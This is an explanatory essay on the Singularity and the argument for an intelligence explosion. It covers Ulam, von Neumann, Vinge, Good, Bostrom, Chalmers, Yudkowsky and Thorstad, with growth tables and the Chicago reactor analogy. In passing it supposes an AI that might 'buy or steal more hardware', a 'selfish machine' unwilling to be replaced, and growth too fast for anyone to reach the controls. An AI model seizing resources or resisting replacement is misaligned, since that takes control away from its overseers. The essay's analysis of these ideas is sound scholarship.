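# The Singularity: the idea of a threshold beyond which advanced AI changes society non-linearly

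## What the Singularity means and where the idea came from

The Singularity is a supposed threshold after which technology changes human affairs non-linearly. Before the threshold, a given amount of technical progress brings a roughly proportionate change in how people work, trade and govern themselves, but after it the same amount brings far more change than past experience would suggest. Most people who use the word today have artificial intelligence in mind, and many of them expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who argues against the idea, says its defenders expect a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents.

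The earliest known use of the term "Singularity", in 1958, referred to technology and human life in general. A quarter of a century later, a novelist tied it to minds greater than human ones. The two versions need different evidence, and much of the argument about the Singularity comes from people defending one and attacking the other.

### Four ways for a quantity to change

"Non-linear" is a loose term. In the table below, every column starts at 1, and the linear, exponential and hyperbolic columns initially grow at 1 percent a year.

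| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Jump at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.8 | 2.23 | 5 | 1 |
| 90 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 | 20 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.72 | no finite value | 20 |

Suppose something starts at size 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 percent a year. If its growth is linear, it adds the same amount, 0.01, every year. If its growth is exponential, the percentage rate stays constant and the size doubles about every 69 years. If its growth is hyperbolic, the percentage rate rises in proportion to its size, reaching 2 percent a year at size 2 and 10 percent at size 10. The first doubling then takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, so an endless series of doublings fits within a century. The size after t years is 100/(100 − t), and the denominator reaches zero at t = 100. A date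 at which a growth equation gives an infinite value is a mathematical singularity. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising. Super-exponential growth is singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date, assuming its equation held throughout.

Exponential growth has no threshold. Each doubling takes as long as the one before, and the point where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. A long record of steady exponential improvement in computer hardware therefore does not by itself point to a Singularity. Either the percentage growth rate has to rise, or something else has to change abruptly in response to the steady improvement.

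The last column shows an abrupt response. Suppose the linear column is a cause, and some outcome stays constant until the cause reaches 1.9. Nothing accelerates beforehand, so the outcome's history gives no warning. In his survey *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) gives an example that he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady pace from a very low start. People are bad at noticing differences among intelligences far below their own, so for years the machines seem to make no progress. Then, still improving at the same pace, they pass through the fairly narrow range of human abilities and soon exceed it.

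It also matters whether a column describes AI capability or society. The Singularity is a claim about society, so a curve of AI performance is at best half the evidence for it. AI capability could follow the hyperbolic column for years while wages, laws and households followed the linear one, because some slow step (testing a drug, building a power station, passing a statute) delayed everything that depended on it. A modest and steady gain in capability could also cause a sudden change in how a society works.

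### An obituary and an essay

The word "singularity" came into this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the design of electronic computers. After von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote a memoir of him, which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed in May 1958. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include a draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of 1957. Ulam's famous sentence about a singularity comes in a passage on von Neumann's tastes, just before a comment on his sense of humour. It follows von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress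 of technology and changes in the way people live, which together seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

Ulam does not mention thinking machines, a date or a mechanism in this sentence, or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The adjective "essential" may come from mathematics. In complex analysis, a function comes arbitrarily close to every value near an essential singularity, whereas near a simpler kind of singularity it goes to infinity. Ulam does not explain the adjective, and he may only have wanted a strong word. If he meant it technically, it suggests a history that stops settling towards any particular value, which is closer to unpredictability than to speed.

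The fullest evidence of what von Neumann may have had in mind dates from 1955, when he tried to explain in *Can We Survive Technology?* why technical progress had begun to endanger the societies that produced it. Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, industry had made energy, control and communications cheaper and faster. Business, government and war still mostly took as long as before, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most processes. Instead, people used the improvements to do larger things, over larger areas, in the same time. Political and economic units grew too, and this expansion absorbed the strains that technology created as long as there was more of the planet to expand into. Von Neumann called that spare room a safety factor, and he thought it was running out. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe had become too small to work as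 military units. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann's argument belongs in the threshold column of the table. The reach of technology grows while the earth stays the same size, and the consequences change in kind once that reach covers the whole earth. He wrote of "the reaching of certain critical relationships", by which he meant that the effects people could produce were now of the same order of magnitude as the globe, so further acceleration could no longer spread outwards. His examples were nuclear energy, automation, faster communications and deliberate control of the climate. Climate control would tie every nation's affairs to every other's, since a measure taken in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries. Some control machines of the day held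 10,000 vacuum tubes, and he expected such machines to run factories and help with economic planning, but he gave computers no special role in the crisis.

He was also cautious about predicting the future. He observed that smaller technical changes than the ones he expected had transformed political and social relationships, and that most people's first guesses about those transformations had been wrong. He advised patience, flexibility and intelligence, and a long series of small, correct decisions.

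Using this essay to interpret Ulam's sentence is an inference, because the essay never uses the word "singularity" and Ulam does not link the conversation to it. The two fit well enough that the inference seems fair, and neither involves superhuman minds. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster is mixed. Ulam thought most of his friend's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but noted that he was wrong to think another calamity extremely likely almost straight after it. The crisis that the essay expected to build up by 1980 did not bring the collapse of the state system either. The mechanism may still be sound. Growing content can break a fixed container, but we cannot predict from this when the container will give way, or whether people will have reinforced it by then.

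### Vinge and greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the core of a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and he compared the transition that would follow to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a writer setting a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

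Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *Technological Singularity*, first written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, causing change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw several routes to this. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might bind people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be an easier route to the Singularity than artificial intelligence in the usual sense.

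Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but disagreed with the idea in it, because he thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

Part of the argument for distinguishing the Singularity from ordinary progress, however fast, is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run such simulations much faster than we can would open a similar gap between itself and us. It could also make further minds, as the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965.

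Vinge expected that without superhuman intelligence, computer hardware would improve until people could no longer manage the design work needed for the next improvement, and performance would then level off. The result would be a golden age but also an end to progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast. In 1998, when critics raised nanotechnology, Vinge similarly argued that machines that build things atom by atom would not bring a Singularity by themselves, because the tools and design problems would become too complex for their human designers. In his view, superhuman intelligence would remove that limit.

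The weak point here is the supposed limit on how much complexity human designers can handle. Vinge offered no measurement of it, and firms routinely build things that no single employee fully understands. Some of his own remarks also blur the distinction between human and superhuman intelligence. In the 1993 essay, he supposed that one person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a well-equipped research community is already superhuman in the sense that matters, the Singularity differs from normal progress only in degree, which weakens a definition based on a difference in kind.

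In the 2005 talk he traced the word "singularity" to mathematics and physics. In mathematics it is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly. He had admitted in 1998 that the label's greatest weakness was that it suggested something going to infinity, which he never meant. Sandberg complains that many people take the technological idea to involve a mathematical singularity and dismiss it as unphysical for that reason alone.

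Even when a model of the Singularity does contain an infinity, that is not enough reason to dismiss the idea. PBS's *Are Singularities Real* points out that the standard equations for shock waves, cracks and a billiard ball bouncing off a hard wall all contain singularities, though all three events occur in reality. The astrophysicist Piet Hut draws the usual conclusion in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), where he argues that a prediction ending in division by zero is a sign that new regularities will set in before the infinity arrives. This is a problem for believers in the Singularity too, because the equation that predicts the change of regime is the wrong one for describing it.

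### Three claims under one name

By the late 1990s the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify it. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a mailing list then debated the subject openly for two weeks. The most lasting contribution came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that people were using the word for at least three separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will at some point become extremely fast, so that its curve is almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that minds well beyond the human level will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know much in advance about what will follow the Singularity.

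Vinge seemed to believe all three, and Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If machines overtook people and progress turned vertical, but the future remained fairly predictable, it was unclear to him whether the Singularity would have happened. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another. Vinge answered that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His own idea was that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for some years more, and that it would bring forms of progress that people would find harder to understand than any in the past. The second claim is considerably weaker than the comparison to a black hole suggests.

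None of the three claims entails another. Verticality could occur without superintelligence if engineers learned to turn a design into an object within hours, since output could then climb steeply for a time with nobody any cleverer than before. Bostrom, like Vinge, thought that design work would then limit progress, but this is an argument about engineering and doesn't affect the logical point. Superintelligence could also arrive without Verticality if machines surpassed people but each improvement was harder than the last, or if they had to wait for experiments and factories as people do. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, treated an abrupt arrival as one scenario among others. He thought that superintelligence would matter greatly even if it came gradually, since human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Vinge's 2005 talk allows for both a soft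 takeoff, which takes years, and a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours. After a soft takeoff, people may disagree about when the transition began and ended.

Unpredictability can also occur without the other two. In von Neumann's essay, ordinary inventions have social consequences that hardly anyone guesses correctly, even though no superhuman minds are involved. The other two can hold without unpredictability, because builders who knew what their superintelligence was trying to achieve might foresee a fair amount of what it would do.

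The three claims can be logically independent and still be statistically related. Someone who gave each claim a 70 percent chance and treated them as unrelated would give all three together about a 34 percent chance. They are surely related, since greater intelligence is the best reason anyone has offered for expecting faster progress, so the joint probability should be higher, though it cannot exceed 70 percent. Evidence for one claim is some evidence for all three together, but it is never enough to establish them all.

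Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the 1998 exchange, divided the territory along other lines. One of his senses is the transcension, in which people turn into something different in kind, by augmenting their brains or by moving their minds into computers. Another is the prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which present methods of forecasting fail; Vinge agreed that this was part of what he had wanted to convey. The remaining sense, the inflexion point, is the least dramatic and the most often forgotten. It supposes that progress follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. If X is the stock of knowledge and K is everything there is to know, the simplest such curve obeys

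dX/dt = gX(K − X)

where g is a constant. While X is small, growth is close to exponential. The increase is at its largest when X reaches half of K, and from then on it shrinks as the remaining discoveries run out. On this view the Singularity is the midpoint, the historically brief passage from a world with almost no technology to one with nearly all the technology there will ever be. The generations living through it would see faster change than their ancestors and also faster change than their descendants.

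Some of these senses conflict. Someone who expects an inflexion point expects a slowdown afterwards, while transcension suggests a successor world that can't be predicted from the old curve. A prediction horizon describes the limits of the forecaster's knowledge more than the world, and it can recede as the forecaster learns. By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings in use. They included a "complexity disaster", an idea von Neumann would have recognised, in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability until there is a crisis. Another was literally infinite progress, which few if any people think plausible. He grouped the most important meanings under accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and he traced this grouping back to Bostrom.

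Yudkowsky later sorted believers in the Singularity into three similar schools, which the LessWrong Wiki associates with Ray Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. Kurzweil's and Vinge's views conflict. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolates the long exponential record of information technology and describes what it will lead to. That works only if the trend remains a good guide up to and past the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail. Because the word "Singularity" has so many senses, Bostrom avoided it in his book on superintelligence and used narrower terms.

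### What the full idea needs

The version that has most currency now, in which AI breaks the continuity of history, is a chain of claims.

The Singularity starts with a self-sustaining loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems enough that each round of improvement leads to at least one more without people having to drive every round. A tool that gives researchers a one-time 20 percent speedup helps them make more progress, but it doesn't start such a loop because the speedup doesn't lead to further ones.

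The loop must also produce growth faster than exponential, at least for a while. A loop can sustain itself and still grow at a constant percentage, as money does in a savings account. The growth rate must keep rising long enough to carry capability well outside the range that people and their institutions have adapted to, though growth need not come near infinity. A sharp threshold in the effects of AI could substitute for a rising growth rate, but anyone who claims this must explain where the threshold lies and why.

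Next, the change has to reach the economy and then institutions. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, does not necessarily keep pace with invention, and a bottleneck, a slow or hard-to-automate step, can limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. Courts, schools and parliaments may respond late, all at once, or hardly at all. Von Neumann's argument bears most directly on this stage, since his subject was what happens to political units when the techniques they rely on outgrow them.

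The last part of the idea is a limit on foresight, which has a mild and a strong form. The mild form, which few would dispute, is that forecasts get worse as change speeds up. The strong form is that nothing useful can be known about what comes after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that anyone who believed the strong form would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they could not tell what present actions would lead to.

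## The nuclear chain-reaction analogy and the argument for an intelligence explosion

The first claim in the idea of the Singularity involves a self-sustaining loop, and nuclear physics has the most exact account of how such a loop starts. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. By 1942 physicists could calculate when this chain reaction would sustain itself. Writers on machine intelligence have used the chain reaction as a comparison since 1950, some in passing and others as the start of a model.

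### When a chain sustains itself

An atom of uranium-235 releases 2.43 neutrons on average when it splits. Many of these neutrons never split another atom, because other material absorbs them or they escape from the pile, the stack of fuel where the reaction takes place. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. It equals 1 when about 41 percent of the neutrons split another atom, 0.98 when 40.3 percent do, and 1.02 when 42 percent do.

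Those two piles are nearly identical, but the chain reaction dies out in one and grows in the other. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, the average number after n generations is 1,000 × kⁿ.

| Generation | k = 0.98 | k = 1 | k = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 133 | 1,000 | 7,245 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 1,000 | about 20 million |

An average of 0.04 neutrons means the chain has died out in at least 96 of every 100 such piles. At k = 1.02, the number of neutrons is 20,000 times its starting value and still growing.

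Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface while fissions happen throughout the volume. Doubling the width of a sphere gives it four times the surface and eight times the volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons gets out. Adding more of the same fuel therefore raises k. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fuel at which each fission causes, on average, at least one more. It depends on the fuel's shape, purity and surroundings.

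Growth per generation depends on k, but growth per second also depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a neutron's ten-millionth generation of descendants appears one second after the neutron is born. At that pace, 500 generations take 50 millionths of a second. A herd of animals with the same k and one new generation a year would take 500 years to produce as many.

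A pile below the critical mass still multiplies the neutrons that enter it. If k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is 0.98, each neutron from outside leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) = 50 neutrons before the chain dies out, including the original. If k is 0.998, it leads to 500. With a steady trickle of neutrons from outside, the number in the pile rises and then levels off, at a higher value the closer k is to 1.

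### Turing's ideas and Good's machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He granted that a person might inject an idea into a machine and see it respond briefly and fall silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Similarly, a neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing until it destroyed the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a smallish proportion of minds, which he called supercritical, one idea may lead to a whole theory, with secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He considered animals very definitely subcritical,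 and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

In this passage, one idea leads to more ideas within a single mind, and no machine builds another. A supercritical machine could keep producing ideas without becoming more intelligent, so supercriticality alone would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Turing came closer to the idea of such an explosion in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). He offered the pile analogy, together with another analogy, as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than as evidence.

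I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, described a chain reaction of machines rather than ideas. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton and beyond for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good predicted "explosive" development in science at that stage, far faster than any before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

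*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

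Good's argument relies heavily on his definition. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it surpasses them at designing machines, so a critic can only doubt that anyone will build it. But Good compared the machine with one person at a time, and no one person designs a modern computer. A machine could be better than every individual engineer and still achieve less than the whole industry. The obvious answer is to run many copies of it, and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. That answer also assumes that the copies are cheap enough to run in large numbers.

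It is also unclear whether the new machines would be better than their own designer or only better than anything people could design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) resolves this in *The Singularity* by pointing out that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it cannot be better than the best machine people can design. If it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

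Good's "unquestionably" is still too strong, because his premises guarantee improvement but put no lower limit on its size. A series of machines with intelligence 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on improves forever without reaching 2. In 1962 Good had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it probably did not. He conceded that a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, but he found other explanations for human limits more acceptable, such as the fact that people with much larger heads would be top-heavy. That is a fair reason to think that human intelligence is not the maximum, but it doesn't establish how quickly the improvements beyond it would shrink.

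In the 1962 essay, Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. His best-known conclusion is that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge includes this condition, but Chalmers leaves it out when he quotes the conclusion. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but this does not refute his argument, which concerns what would follow if someone did build one.

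### The Chicago reactor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large a return an AI would get from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. Good had skipped this question when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first critical nuclear reaction, which physicists produced in December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago.

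The pile was a giant doorknob-shaped stack of uranium and graphite bricks. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. As his team added the 57th, they held the reaction down by inserting wooden rods coated with neutron-absorbing cadmium. They then pulled a rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or about 16,000-fold growth.

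The multiplication factor, k, was only 1.0006. Growth was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the chain reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had been enough to bring k to 1.0006 by themselves, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

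Yudkowsky's figures imply an average generation time of about a tenth of a second for the pile as it ran, and about a ten-thousandth of a second in the prompt case. Growth per generation is the same in both, but in the prompt case nobody could have reached the controls in time. A similar question for AI is which steps the feedback loop needs to sustain itself. An AI might be able to improve its own code within hours, while a new chip factory takes years. If the loop can't sustain itself without new factories, capability grows only as fast as they can be built. If software improvements are enough by themselves, it could grow much faster.

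Yudkowsky denied arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used the nuclear pile to distinguish three views about the return on thinking.

He called the case where k is below 1 an intelligence fizzle. Most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. An AI that puts work w into improving itself might therefore gain only log(w), and reinvesting that gain would add almost nothing. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Engineers might build a machine as capable as von Neumann and then find that a million copies achieve little more than one.

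Yudkowsky tentatively attributed to Hanson the view that k is slightly above 1, which would produce an intelligence combustion. On this view, the world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Artificial workers would join it gradually, and each would contribute at most a tiny fraction of progress. The growth rate would rise continuously, perhaps until the economy took between a month and a year to double.

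In an intelligence explosion, prompt k is well above 1. Yudkowsky argued that people have never been able to use the profits of agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent. It might rewrite its software, or buy or steal more hardware, before it needed any new factories. He added that natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified. It also concerns what blind selection could do to brains, which is quite different from what engineers can do to software.

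### Chalmers's route from AI to AI++

Chalmers wanted an argument with numbered premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

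1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales make the argument much less dramatic than most talk of a takeoff.

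He offered two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Premise 2 depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as he put it, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation is not extendible either, since a more accurate emulation would not be more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

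Premise 3 is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If it and every successor can design a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves, the systems pass 100 times human level in 49 rounds. The crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

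The proportionality thesis fits the reactor analogy if the things that multiply are improvements. If k is the size of each improvement relative to the one that made it possible, the thesis is that k is at least 1. If k measured the growth of intelligence itself, any steady percentage growth would count as supercritical, including interest on a savings account. The table below starts with a 10 percent gain and gives later gains on a logarithmic scale, so that they can be added up.

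| k for improvements | Rounds to reach 100 times human level | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 35 | none |
| 1 | 49 | none |
| 0.98 | 168 | about 117 times |
| 0.9 | never | about 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | never | about 1.2 times |

In the row for k = 0.98, each round achieves less than the last, so the process strictly fizzles, but it still reaches 100 times human level first. At 0.97 the ceiling drops to about 24 times, so anyone relying on a long fizzle needs k to be very close to 1. This also explains why Chalmers could weaken his thesis. It only had to hold for one class of systems over perhaps 100 rounds, not for every possible mind or all the way to infinity.

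Converting the number of rounds into years requires an estimate of how long each round takes. Chalmers expected AI+ to run on much faster hardware than the brain, and he described a separate "speed explosion" that Solomonoff and the young Yudkowsky had each proposed. Suppose machines design the chips they run on, and computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the machines experience time. Each doubling then takes half as long in calendar time as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers observed that the laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings, and Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete". The calculation also holds only if thinking is the only slow part of making a chip.

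Another worry is that "intelligence" may not be one measurable thing. Chalmers replied that the argument needs only some self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, where an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have G. Other capacities will explode too if they depend closely enough on G. The question is then whether this holds for the abilities people care about, such as curing diseases, waging war or making peace, each of which may be only loosely connected to programming. Chalmers thought the connection more plausible for science than for happiness.

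Chalmers defined a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have. Sheer difficulty does not count, because including it would make the argument trivial. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, and Chalmers considered these the most likely. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or an AI+ may see that creating a successor is against its own interests, as Good's selfish machine did. Chalmers separated defeaters from structural obstacles, which are reasons why the capacity might not amplify itself at all. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of these.

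### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most detailed philosophical critique, and it focuses on that obstacle. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He argues that no one has given good reason to expect the growth that is supposed to follow, though he does not claim that such growth is physically impossible.

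Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the time between catches grows. Each billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that returns diminish because of the problems themselves, not the people working on them, so artificial researchers would face the same difficulty. He adds that even a slight decline in returns becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

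The best reply also comes from the chip figures. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. In ordinary industry that extra effort has to come from new people and money, but in a self-improving system the product supplies it. If each doubling of capability increased effective research effort by more than 14 percent, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find at the historical rate. The loop therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, not on falling research productivity alone. Chips are only a rough guide to this for AI, and measured returns to AI research are a separate question. On compounding, the table above supports Thorstad if each round's gain is 10 percent smaller than the last. If it is 2 percent smaller,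 his conclusion holds only after a hundredfold rise.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks follows from arithmetic. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and it is implausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, reaches a similar result by simulating agents that look for useful hypotheses and test them one at a time. More intelligent agents choose better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

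That result follows largely from the assumption that intelligence never shortens a test or makes one unnecessary. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and improving software is one of them. Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, such as getting more out of the hardware it already has. A great deal could also change even if progress were capped. If technical progress became ten times faster and stayed at that rate, a century's worth would arrive in a decade. Bottlenecks are a strong objection to a takeoff within days but a much weaker one to a takeoff within decades, which was all Chalmers claimed.

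A similar objection appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if too much power goes through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any path of improvement will eventually meet resource limits or laws of physics and slow down. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but argues that the human brain is unlikely to be close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had just reached the upper bound. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and in 2010 he thought that software, not hardware, was the main obstacle to AI. Any limit rules out literally infinite growth, but it would stop an intelligence explosion only if it were fairly near the human level, and Thorstad does not estimate where it lies.

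He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers's argument also depends on the scale. He admits that if it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, so "proportionate" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the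 measure. The relevant measure for the loop is how much a system adds to the design of the next one, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings show.

Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly with one comparison. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that the comparison conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

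He also criticizes Bostrom's 2014 argument. Bostrom calculated an AI's rate of progress by dividing the design effort that goes into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He got runaway growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and he illustrated this with capacity that doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

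Thorstad has the stronger argument here. One anecdote about Turing cannot support a claim about 100 successive generations of machines, and Bostrom's illustration gets the history of effort wrong. A defender can reply that Thorstad demands too much, because Chalmers needs proportionality only within a limited range and nobody has shown that k is below 1 either. Both points are correct, but they leave the growth premise open without giving a positive reason to believe it. That would require measurements of how much AI systems contribute to building their successors, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had.

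### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The reactor comparison is most useful for what it shows about thresholds. Someone watching only the neutron level would have seen it rise and then plateau after each pull of the control rod. The last pull looked like the others, but the level kept rising. Yudkowsky notes that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had simply trusted the graph to continue as before, or had piled on bricks to see what happened. Similarly, a long record of AI improvements that each gave a modest boost and then ran out is weak evidence that the next one will run out too.

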